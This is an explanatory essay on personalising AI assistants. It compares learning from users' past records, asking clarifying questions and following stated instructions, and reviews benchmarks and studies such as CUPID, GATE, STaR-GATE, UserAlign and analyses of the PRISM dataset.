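All these methods assume that several imperfect records are better than one. Suppose a user is equally likely to want short or detailed answers. Each past record points to the right preference with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the system follows the majority. With three records, the majority is right with probability 0.784, compared with 0.7 for a single record. This is the sum of the probabilities that all three are right (0.343) and that exactly two are (0.441).

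| Records | Majority is right | Gain from the last two records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | – |
| 3 | 78.4% | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 83.7% | 5.3 points |
| 7 | 87.4% | 3.7 points |
| 9 | 90.1% | 2.7 points |

The first record improves on a coin toss by 20 points, while the eighth and ninth together add less than 3. Two more records can change the outcome only if the majority was a single vote and both new records go against it, which happens less often as the total grows.

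The benefit of having more records depends heavily on how independent they are. If all five come from one afternoon when the user was in a hurry, and so repeat the same signal, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single record. A system that treated the five as independent would also be overconfident. They would always agree, and it would calculate a 98.6% chance of being right. In a milder case, the records are copies of one another half the time and independent otherwise. The majority of five is then right 76.8% of the time, and no number of records can raise this above 85%.

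Records from another context can do more harm. Suppose the user wants short answers at work and detailed ones at home, and now asks something at home. Each work record has only a 0.3 probability of indicating the right preference for home. If the system follows the majority of one, three or five work records, it is right 30%, 21.6% or 16.3% of the time, so adding work records makes it less accurate. With two records from home and three from work, the majority is right 41.5% of the time, compared with 70% for a single record from home.

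### Preferences that depend on context

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick out the relevant records. In its example, a researcher wants help writing a paper. The researcher focuses on classical methods when working with Dr Chen, because of past disagreements, but embraces computational methods when working with Dr Park, who advocates them.

The benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet created the users, their circumstances and the conversations. A simulated user opened each conversation by naming the relevant person, place, tool or activity, then hinted at what was wrong with the answers until one fully satisfied the user's preference. Human annotators checked that the conversations expressed the preferences and that the new request did not reveal them. The researchers revised about 9% of the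 histories.

In a third of the histories, at least one earlier conversation has the same context and preference as the new request. Another third include such a conversation and also a conflicting preference from a different context. In the rest, the user's preference in the same context has reversed over time.

Models had to state the preference that applied to the new request and, separately, answer the request. GPT-4o split the true and inferred preferences into smaller requirements and compared them. Precision is the share of inferred requirements that were correct, recall is the share of true requirements that the model found, and F1 combines the two. GPT-4o also scored the answers out of 10.

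| Model | F1, all conversations | F1, relevant conversations only | Answer score, all conversations | Answer score, preference stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 76.3 | 7.16 | 9.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 70.8 | 7.68 | 9.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 71.4 | 6.47 | 9.45 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 65.8 | 6.46 | 9.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 52.5 | 4.76 | 7.36 |

None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. Removing the irrelevant conversations raised F1 by roughly 20 to 30 points for most of them, so much of the difficulty was in choosing the right records. Among 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst inferences, 86% took a preference from the wrong context. When the researchers stated the preference outright, most models followed it well, which supports the case for instructions as much as the case for history. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current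 ones would probably do better.

Most models did worst when another context supplied a conflicting preference. To the researchers' surprise, they did best when the user had changed their mind, probably because they gave more weight to recent conversations, which are the relevant ones after a change. Summaries of each conversation helped the weaker models, raising Mistral 7B's F1 by 13 points, but slightly lowered the reasoning models' scores. The summaries also did little to improve precision, so they helped models extract preferences but not choose between them.

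CUPID tests whether a model can identify which of a user's preferences applies in the current context. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether the model can decide if a lasting preference should affect the answer at all.

A standing instruction could hold preferences like these. The preferences in CUPID average 18 tokens each, so a simulated user's eight would probably fit within the 1,500 characters that ChatGPT allows on its free plan. Working out what to write is harder. The researcher would have to realise in advance that the choice of methods depends on the collaborator, write a rule for each one, and revise the rules whenever someone joined or the researcher's own view changed. A single rule such as "focus on classical methods" would be wrong for every paper with Dr Park.

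Compressing the history into a single direction has a similar weakness. If the researcher's revisions go in one direction with Dr Chen and the opposite direction with Dr Park, averaging them may cancel both out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one vector can't switch between conflicting preferences depending on the task.

Real requests can also be harder than CUPID's, which always name the one thing that determines the preference. If the researcher writes only "tighten the methods section", a model could know both preferences and still have no way to tell which applies.

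## The case for asking the user before answering

When the researcher writes "tighten the methods section", the assistant could ask whether this is the paper with Dr Chen or the one with Dr Park. A short reply would resolve an ambiguity that even a long history could not. Advocates of clarifying questions argue that such cases are common, because the information missing from both the request and the history often concerns a new situation or something the user has yet to decide.

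A user's history can also be ambiguous even when it covers the right subject. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who likes reading about tennis. A few articles they enjoyed could fit either an interest in professional tennis or a wish to improve their own serve. The history may also describe the wrong person. If a user is choosing a retirement present for a colleague, it contains plenty of evidence about the user's tastes and perhaps none about the colleague's.

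Questions may help people form a preference as well as report one. In an experiment by the same researchers, participants described which email addresses software should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted a .edu address. They had probably not thought about universities when writing the rule. A question about a .edu address would have exposed this oversight, which a standing instruction would have left in place.

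### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of asking the user before answering is older than language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for software that offers help on its own initiative. One is that a system that is unsure what the user intends should be able to ask, but should consider that the question might bother the user needlessly.

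Horvitz applied the principles in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. To choose, it compared the expected utility of each option. An option's expected utility is the average of how good the outcome would be if the user wanted help and how good it would be if they did not, weighted by the probability of each case.

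In an invented example, LookOut scores 1 if it helps when the user wants help or does nothing when they don't, and 0 if it gets either wrong. Asking scores 0.8, because it leads to the right outcome but 0.2 is deducted for interrupting the user. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting scores p on average and doing nothing scores 1 − p. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. If the user is concentrating on something else and the deduction rises to 0.4, asking is best only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

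Horvitz also described an alternative to asking, which is to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the most likely week and let the user finish. A language model can similarly give a short answer that is easy to extend. When a partial answer is useful and easy to correct, the case for asking is weaker.

### The value of a question

LookOut asked about a single goal, so it did not have to choose among many possible questions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, dealt with a harder case, in which a pregnant woman is deciding whether to have a test for Down's syndrome. Two tests were available, and the more accurate one carried a higher risk of miscarriage. The best choice therefore depended on how she felt about each of more than 70 possible outcomes, which were too many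 to ask about.

Their method starts with a probability distribution over preferences, estimated from other people. It asks the question with the highest value of information, meaning the one whose answer should improve the decision most on average, then updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from following its current recommendation, compared with the best choice for that patient, falls below a set threshold.

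Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives each question a cost, which covers the user's time and mental effort. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the benefit of a question to a language model in the same way as the earlier work. Subtracting Boutilier's cost gives the net value of asking question q:

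value(q) = E_r[max_y E(U(y) | h, q, r)] − max_y E(U(y) | h) − c(q)

Here h is what the assistant already knows, r is the user's reply, y is a possible answer, and U(y) is a score for how good that answer would be for the user. E is the expected value, or average. The first term is the expected score of the best answer the assistant could give after hearing the reply, averaged over the possible replies. The second term is the expected score of the best answer it could give now. The last term, c(q), is the penalty for asking.

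The value of a clarifying question depends on what the user will do with the assistant's response. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a user requesting a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Either detail would make the picture more accurate, but the question about the table is probably more useful if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

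The earlier example of a user who wants either short or detailed answers shows how history affects the calculation. The system has five independent records, each right with probability 0.7. Suppose an answer scores 1 if its length is right and 0 if it is wrong, asking a question deducts 0.1, and the user's reply is always true. Asking then guarantees the right length, so the gain before the deduction is 1 minus the probability that the system would have chosen correctly without asking.

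| How the five records split | How often this happens | Majority is right | Gain from asking | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 98.6% | 0.014 | −0.086 |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 92.7% | 0.073 | −0.027 |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70.0% | 0.300 | 0.200 |

Asking is worthwhile only when the records split three to two. A system that never asks scores 0.837 on average, and one that always asks scores 0.900, so under these assumptions a single question is better than five records. A system that asks only after a three-to-two split scores 0.925, because it uses the records to skip unnecessary questions.

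The user's past records and their reply to a question can both mislead the system. If the five records all come from the same hurried afternoon, the system will be overconfident and won't ask, although asking would have given a net gain of 0.20. If replies are right only 80% of the time, asking after a three-to-two split in the records raises the system's accuracy from 70% to 80%, which only just offsets the burden of asking.

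Boutilier's main point is that judging questions one at a time can undervalue them. Suppose an assistant is choosing a restaurant. A safe choice scores 0.6 for everyone. A long tasting menu scores 1 if the user eats everything and has the whole evening free, and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Asking only about food doesn't help, because even after a favourable reply the tasting menu scores just 0.5 on average, so the assistant would still recommend the safe choice. But if the assistant also asks about the evening whenever the first reply is favourable, its average score rises from 0.6 to 0.7. It asks 1.5 questions on average, so if each question lowers the score by 0.05, the net gain is 0.025.

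Boutilier therefore treats questioning as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of a series of decisions in which the decision-maker cannot observe something relevant, here the user's preferences, and has to infer it from evidence. The best policy accounts for which later questions each reply would make worthwhile. Calculating this policy exactly is usually impractical, so Boutilier proposes approximations.

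### Letting a language model write the questions

The decision-theoretic methods depended on questions in a rigid format. To find out how much someone values an outcome, Chajewska and colleagues would ask them to choose between getting it for certain and taking a gamble that yields either the best or the worst outcome. People find these questions hard and often answer inconsistently.

A language model can ask the user questions in ordinary words, as in Li and colleagues' generative active task elicitation (GATE). They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative but easy to answer. One version asked open-ended questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third made up examples for the user to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. Questioning ended after five minutes. The method has no trained reward for choosing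 questions, so their quality depends on GPT-4 itself.

The researchers tested GATE with 388 people on three tasks: recommending articles, checking email addresses, and judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted how each participant would judge new cases. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. By the end of the session, GATE's predictions were better than those based on paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three tasks, although the study was too small to confirm this for the moral task. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and sometimes less demanding.

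On the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. This may be due to chance or to mistakes like the .com rule.

Participants also said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated, which supports the idea that an exchange can help people form preferences. The questions did not seem to push people towards particular views, since those who answered questions accepted the new cases at about the same rates as those who wrote paragraphs. However, this comparison would not show changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

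Five minutes is a long time for a user to spend answering questions to get a single response. GATE makes more sense when the preferences will guide many later decisions, as with article recommendations. The conversation then serves as a standing instruction, and the model's questions help the user work out what it should contain.

### Training models to ask useful questions

GATE relies on a model that already asks good questions. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models to do this in *STaR-GATE*. They cite evidence that the usual preference fine-tuning makes models less likely to ask follow-up questions, since it rewards good answers to a single message.

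In their method, GPT-4 reads a task and a description of an invented user, and writes an ideal answer for that user. Mixtral simulates the user. Mistral 7B, the model being trained, sees only the task and asks the simulated user questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pairing of task and user, and kept the one with the highest reward. The reward is the log probability that the original Mistral 7B assigns to GPT-4's ideal answer, given the conversation. They trained the model on the questions from the best conversations and its own final answers, then repeated the process. They fixed the length of each conversation in advance, at up to three turns, so the model did not learn when to stop.

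After two rounds of training, the model gave answers that GPT-4 judged more suitable than the original model's for 72% of tasks. Better questions seem to account for only part of this gain, because the trained model had also learned to use the replies. When the original model wrote the answers from the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and then fell back to 50%. When the researchers trained the model on questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions.

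The reward is only as good as GPT-4's idea of an ideal answer. One of the invented users, Zara, is an astrophysicist who exchanges enigmatic letters with a stranger. GPT-4's ideal answer on preparing for a job interview advises her to expect questions as surprising as the letters. This answer is over-personalised, and training on the reward encourages a model to ask about private matters that have nothing to do with the interview.

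Pranav M R and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding the assistant for recovering specific missing details. They start with a thorough description of a photograph, break it into separate details, and hide between 1 and 15 of them. Another model turns the rest into a short request. The assistant asks a simulated user about the picture and then writes a full description for an image generator. The simulated user knows all the details but should reveal only what the assistant asks about. The reward is the share of hidden details that appear in the final description.

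For each request, the researchers ran 32 conversations and trained the assistant, Qwen3-8B, to favour those with above-average rewards. A detail that the assistant can guess from the request raises all 32 rewards about equally, so it has little effect on training. The researchers limited the number of questions to the number of hidden details, rather than deducting from the reward for each question. In one version, the simulated user could also lose patience and stop earlier.

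With a patient simulated user and one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant could not ask anything, it recovered about 14% with or without this training, so the improvement came from the questions rather than better guessing. When the trained assistant had to decide for itself when to stop asking, it usually asked too few questions, and the share of details recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

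The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people. In each round, a participant looked at a target image, wrote a request for it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The results below are averages for each round. Similarity is on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gain is the difference between an image made from the original request and one made after the questions.

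| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity to the target image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People got better results from fewer questions and in less time, even though they read and wrote more. Both gains in similarity were small, perhaps because the requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words, and left less to recover. But participants who could look at the target throughout still left out details that the questions recovered. This is good evidence that people's requests are incomplete even when they know exactly what they want. The experiment does not show whether questions help people who are still deciding what they want, because the target image fixed the preference in advance.

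### Asking the user to choose between answers

Some preferences are easier to recognise than to describe. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) propose UserAlign, which shows the user pairs of answers and asks which is better. It first generates a pool of 20 written answers or 40 images and represents each as a list of numbers. It assumes the user tends to prefer the answer whose numbers have the higher weighted total, as in the earlier example with technical detail and plainness.

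Suppose those are the only two dimensions, and the user prefers an answer that rates 1 for detail and 0 for plainness to one with the opposite ratings. This one choice means that the user's weight for detail is at least as high as their weight for plainness, so the system discards the half of the possible combinations in which plainness has the higher weight.

For each comparison, UserAlign pairs the answer that looks best under its current estimate of the weights with the answer that could beat it by the widest margin under any weights still possible. It chooses the pair without a trained reward. The margin is the most the user could lose if the system stopped now, and UserAlign stops when this possible loss falls below a threshold.

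UserAlign needs few comparisons because it assumes every choice is consistent and free of error. The version without this assumption narrows the possibilities much more slowly. But under the assumption, one careless choice can rule out the user's real preference. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session on one task.

They tested the method first on simulated users and then on 960 real participants. The real participants made a fixed number of comparisons, so this part did not test the stopping rule. The table shows how often participants who chose according to their own tastes preferred the selected answer to the model's default.

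| How the system selected the answer | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the comparisons | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| From choices between random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement came from asking for comparisons at all. Choosing the pairs carefully added 6 to 9 percentage points for food and only 2 to 3 for images, a difference within the margin of error. Participants who played an assigned character benefited more from UserAlign, perhaps because a short description gave them a simpler and more consistent preference to follow.

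Ten comparisons may be reasonable for choosing an illustration, but few people would read ten pairs of answers to decide what to cook. UserAlign also starts over with each request. The researchers suggest using a person's earlier choices to reduce the number of comparisons.

### Learning when to stop asking

None of these training methods teaches a model to weigh the benefit of another question against the downside of asking it. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) includes that downside as a penalty in the reward. It returns to Boutilier's formulation, with a language model as the decision-maker. The model sees only the conversation, not the task the user has in mind or how much of it they have made clear so far. At each turn it can send another message or commit to a task, which ends the questioning.

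In their shopping test, a simulated user might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" when the real task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The simulated user becomes more specific as the conversation continues. After each turn, the researchers separately ask the model to rank 15 similar products by how likely each is to be the right one. When the model commits, it receives this reward:

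reward = 1.5 × rank score − 0.02 × number of turns

The rank score is 1 if the right product is at the top of the list and 0 if it is at the bottom. Moving the product up one place is therefore worth 1.5 / 14, or about 0.107, while each turn carries a penalty of 0.02. Up to five extra turns are worthwhile if they move the right product up one place. A developer who thought users were less patient could raise the penalty. The researchers used these values for evaluation and other values for training.

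Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, this way raised its average reward from 0.24 to 0.62 on new shopping tasks with vague opening requests. The model ranked the right product first in 23.6% of cases, up from 15.2%, and took 7.9 turns instead of 8.9. The share of cases in which it was confident but wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%.

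These are large improvements on a poor starting point. The rewards imply that the right product's average position rose from about eleventh to about eighth out of 15, which is the average for a list in random order. Even so, the trained model put the right product first much more often than the 6.7% expected by chance. It also became better at recognising when it did not know, which any system needs to decide whether to ask.

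To check their simulator, Dai and colleagues replaced it with real people in conversations with three models. The models identified the right product 40.9% of the time with real people and 42.0% with simulated users, after about 13 turns in both cases. But the participants already knew what they were describing, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the vaguest requests with real people. The check therefore supports simulating users who already have a preference, but not users who are still forming one.

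## Whether people can say what they want

In the experiments with target images and products, participants had something definite to describe. People have no such target when they describe how an assistant should answer, and the three positions differ on whether they can put these preferences into words. If they can't, a model that follows instructions perfectly will still disappoint them, and their replies to clarifying questions may be no more reliable than their instructions. Inferring preferences from behaviour is much less necessary if people can describe them accurately.

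### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to the mental processes behind their judgements. People sometimes don't notice what influenced them, or notice it but don't realise it had an effect. When they explain a choice, they tend to rely on a plausible theory of what should have mattered, so their explanation is right only if that theory is right. A user who says they chose an answer for its accuracy may have chosen it for its neat headings.

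The psychologist Paul Slovic raised a different difficulty in his 1995 paper *The Construction of Preference*. People often form a preference only when someone asks for it, so their answer can depend on how the question is put.

More recent work suggests that people have more insight into their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who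 saw all of a participant's choices judged the weights less accurately, so participants seemed to have some direct knowledge of their own reasons.

Morris and colleagues think that earlier studies underestimated how well people can describe their own choices, because those studies assumed that everyone weighs up every attribute. Only about 40% of their participants did so, and the rest took shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. But all the participants could see the nine attributes, and "size" meant the same thing when they described their choices as when they made them. Someone writing instructions for an assistant has no list of the ways its answers could vary.

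### Comparing survey answers with ratings

Much of the evidence about language models comes from PRISM, the dataset that Li and colleagues used to test P-DPO. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it from 1,500 participants between 22 November and 22 December 2023 and described it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first completed a survey, using a slider to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They also described in their own words how an AI should behave, which resembled a standing instruction, but the models never saw these descriptions.

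Most participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so it would not influence later ratings. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest. Afterwards, they rated that model's first answer on the attributes from the survey, said how much each attribute had mattered to their choice, and wrote comments.

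Kirk and colleagues found that the survey answers correlated only weakly with the ratings people gave after each conversation. They call the preferences expressed in these ratings "contextual" rather than "revealed", because economists use "revealed preference" for a set of assumptions that let them infer preferences from choices.

Some survey answers also did little to distinguish one person from another. On average, people rated the importance of helpfulness at about 90 out of 100, factuality at 89 and good writing at 87, so a standing instruction to be helpful and accurate would give an assistant no new information. Opinions differed much more on whether an AI should reflect the user's values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26.

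### Estimating what people reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether people's stated priorities match what they reward when they rate answers. They analysed 1,396 PRISM participants' ratings of 29,347 responses to opening messages, and measured twelve features of each response. Seven were stand-ins for attributes in the survey, such as similarity in meaning between the response and the request for helpfulness, and the frequency of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. The survey had not mentioned the other five: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and phrases typical of refusals, such as "As an AI".

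Their method estimates how many rating points go with more of each feature. In simplified form, it is:

rating = a + Σₖ (βₖ + γₖSₖ)xₖ + model + position + error

Here a is a baseline for each conversation, so the method compares only responses that the same person rated for the same request. The variable xₖ is the amount of feature k in a response, in standard deviations from the average for that conversation. The weight βₖ is how many rating points go with one extra standard deviation of the feature. Sₖ is how important the person said the matching attribute was, compared with their other six priorities. The model and position terms account for differences in overall model quality and for the order of responses on the screen.

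γₖ is the change in the weight when the person's stated priority rises by one standard deviation. If people reward what they say they value, γₖ should be positive.

Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points, followed by relevance to the request at 3.69. Refusal phrases were associated with a loss of 2.14 points, and phrases urging caution made almost no difference. Stated priorities barely changed the weights on the seven stand-ins. The average γ was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero.

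This result fits Nisbett and Wilson's view, but the features may have been poor measures of what people had in mind. For example, participants' judgements of how factual a response was had almost no relation to its numbers and capitalised words, though they tended to judge longer responses more factual.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried a measure based on other people's perceptions. They averaged half of the participants' judgements of each model on each attribute, such as safety or creativity. They then tested whether participants in the other half gave higher ratings to models perceived as strong on the attributes they prioritised. The average γ was now 0.93, with a standard error of 0.23. A third measure, which combined all twelve features according to how well they predicted people's perceptions, gave 0.42.

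People who said they cared about safety, for instance, gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found safe. Some people being more sensitive to quality in general does not alone explain this result for reputations, because the average γ was −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute.

Abstract priorities are therefore informative, but the effect is small, at less than one point on a 100-point scale. The best and worst ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points. In an analysis that included all three measures, the effect of reputation was weakest for values and creativity, at 0.17 and 0.31, and neither was clearly different from zero. These are matters of taste, where an assistant most needs information about what the individual wants. A reputation also belongs to a whole model, so it is more useful for choosing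 between assistants than for deciding how one of them should write its next answer.

### Asking for shorter or longer answers

Participants' comments were more informative about length. Chen and colleagues found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers in their comments and 24% asked for longer or more detailed ones. They then tested whether the requests a person made in other conversations predicted how much length affected that person's ratings.

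For each standard deviation towards requesting shorter answers, the weight people put on length fell by 0.78 points, or about 14% of its average. With only requests from earlier conversations, it fell by 0.68 points. People's relative priorities across the seven abstract attributes did not detectably improve predictions of how they would weight length.

This suggests that the instruction "keep it under 100 words" is more useful than "be clear and helpful". A person may not realise how much length affects their ratings but still be able to say that an answer is too long. However, participants made these requests after seeing some answers, and might not have thought of them when writing a standing instruction in advance.

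The analysis was exploratory, and the search for requests was crude. An independent reader agreed with about three-quarters of the requests the search found, and estimated that the search had missed about four in five of the requests in the comments. Requests had no detectable relation to the weight on length in the same conversation, which is odd if they simply describe what the person rewarded. This may be because the comments covered the whole conversation, while the analysis used ratings of only the first set of answers.

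People's explanations of particular choices were less useful for this purpose. The reasons they gave closely matched how well they thought the response had done on the attribute they named, but had little relation to its measured features. Someone who chose a long answer might sincerely say that it was informative, but a model couldn't learn from this that length helped create that impression.

### Learning the weights from ratings

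People don't have to explain what they want if it can be inferred from what they reward, and the PRISM ratings suggest that people do differ in what they reward. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, Chen and colleagues estimated an average weight on length of 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. Someone one standard deviation below average would hardly reward length at all (0.06), while someone one standard deviation above would reward it almost twice as much as the average person (0.40).

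The researchers call these differences stable because they persist across a person's conversations. But the PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so the ratings cannot show whether a taste for long answers lasts for months. The weight on length also varied as much between one person's conversations as between people.

Estimating any individual's weights was much harder. The researchers split each person's conversations at random into two halves and estimated the weights separately from each. Reliable estimates would correlate strongly between the halves, but the average correlation was 0.021. People had a median of six conversations, and what someone seemed to reward in three of them barely predicted what they seemed to reward in the other three.

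The differences between people could still be real, because the correlations were just as low, at 0.006 to 0.044, when the researchers simulated people who did differ by the estimated amounts. Doubling the differences raised the correlations to 0.133 at most. The ratings were too few and too noisy to measure the differences reliably. The earlier calculation assumed that each record pointed to the right preference 70% of the time, which looks generous given these results.

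Chen and colleagues also tested how much adding personal information improves predictions of which of two responses someone will rate higher. A pooled model based on the features of each response was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how accuracy changed when they added personal information or replaced the pooled model with a better one.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
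|---|---|---|
| Add requests and comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add which models the person had rated highly | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add the person's own description of how an AI should behave | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Add stated priorities, matched with models' reputations | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
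| Add stated priorities, matched with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The best personal information added about one correct prediction in every 770 pairs, compared with one in 90 for the better pooled model. Observing people's behaviour improved predictions no more than using their comments, and neither helped much. Some information made predictions worse, presumably because the model picked up chance patterns in it.

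The test of people's own descriptions was weak. It measured whether a response resembled the description in meaning, but a response can follow "be concise" without resembling those words. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well a model would do if it could read and follow the description.

PRISM also reflects the technology of late 2023. It instructed its models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so participants who rewarded length may have been choosing 60 words over 30, and might not prefer 900 words to 300. About 13% of the responses stopped mid-sentence because they reached a limit. Longer histories might allow better estimates of personal weights, although the gains from personal fine-tuning in PRISM-X were also marginal.

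### Readers' tastes and their choices

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger advantage for learning from readers' choices than from their stated preferences. Sixty readers completed a survey about how often and why they read, which genres they enjoyed, and how much they valued qualities such as rich characters and original style. Each then chose between 100 pairs of short extracts from fiction and poetry. A small model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted 75.8% of the other ten correctly, and about 70% when trained on 15. Methods that used the survey answers mostly scored between 50% and 63%.

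The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers tested the personal model after each of ten rounds of training and reported the best result. Each test contained only ten choices, so the best result is partly due to luck. Someone who took such a test ten times, guessing by coin toss, would average about 74% on their best attempt. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, so luck presumably contributed less here, but it is hard to say how much less.

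A simpler method, which didn't involve choosing a best round, predicted 62.4% of choices from a reader's own record. The language model o4-mini reached 61.4% from the survey answers and demographic details alone. On these figures, what readers said about themselves predicted their choices almost as well as their records did. But some of o4-mini's accuracy may come from general patterns in what readers like, because it could predict the majority's choice about two-thirds of the time with no information about the readers.

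Chung and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the survey helped so little. It may have left out what mattered, 60 readers may be too few for a model to learn how survey answers relate to choices, or readers' stated preferences may conflict with those their choices reveal. The survey was also abstract, since a reader who rates "skillful and rich language" as very important has not said which of two passages has it.

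Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, made a similar comparison using PRISM. They gave users' self-descriptions and stated preferences to GPT-4 Turbo, which predicted the users' choices correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They take this as a sign that stated preferences may not be enough, but caution that the test was not comprehensive. The result may instead mean that GPT-4 Turbo was a poor judge of what people like, since Chen and colleagues' pooled model did better with no information about the person, though the two tests were set up differently.

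Drift learns from a user's choices between responses. It describes the user as a weighted mixture of about 40 traits, such as "concise" or "empathetic". A small model scores a response for conciseness by calculating how much more probable the response becomes when the prompt asks for a concise assistant instead of an ordinary one. A trait's weight is positive if the responses the user chose score higher on it than those they rejected.

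Drift predicted about 70% of one PRISM user's remaining choices after learning from 50 comparisons. Another user, who had said they used language models only for learning languages, made choices that favoured concise answers and went against old-fashioned English and proverbs. These preferences make sense for a learner, who might never have thought to put them in an instruction. But Kim and colleagues tested only six PRISM users, selected because each had supplied more than 50 comparisons. The average PRISM user supplied 19.5, so most of the others may have too few for the method to work.

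### When habits conflict with goals

Even an assistant that could learn exactly what people reward should not necessarily always provide it. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who is learning a new subject and keeps asking for direct answers. An assistant that adapts to this habit will supply them, while one that aims to help the user learn might offer hints instead. Ziems and colleagues raise but do not settle the questions of which preference should dominate and what systems should do about habits that people might not endorse on reflection.

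Students' preferences are an unreliable guide to what helps them learn. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) found that students' judgements about which mnemonics, or memory aids, helped them learn agreed poorly with which ones did. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which tested a tutoring system on simulated students, recommends that real tutors combine students' preferences with measures of learning. It adds that students should be able to see and change the teaching style the system has chosen for them.

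There are still good reasons to give the student a direct answer. They may have a deadline, learn well from worked solutions, or be stuck on a step that has little to do with what they are trying to learn. The request is also a stated preference, so the conflict is partly between a general goal and a specific instruction that the student has given. Since both are explicit, the ordering in OpenAI's rules would favour the request because it came later.

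The assistant should give the student's habit less weight than their request. If the student asks for the solution, the assistant should normally give it. But it should not store "prefers direct answers" and apply that when the student writes only "I'm stuck on question 4". Here the student hasn't said what kind of help they want, so their stated wish to learn is the better guide, and the assistant could ask whether they would like a hint or the full solution.

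The goal should also take priority when the student has foreseen the conflict. Suppose they write a standing instruction, "Don't give me the solution until I've tried, even if I ask for it". If later instructions always took priority, a single request made when the student was tired would override it, even though they wrote it for that situation.

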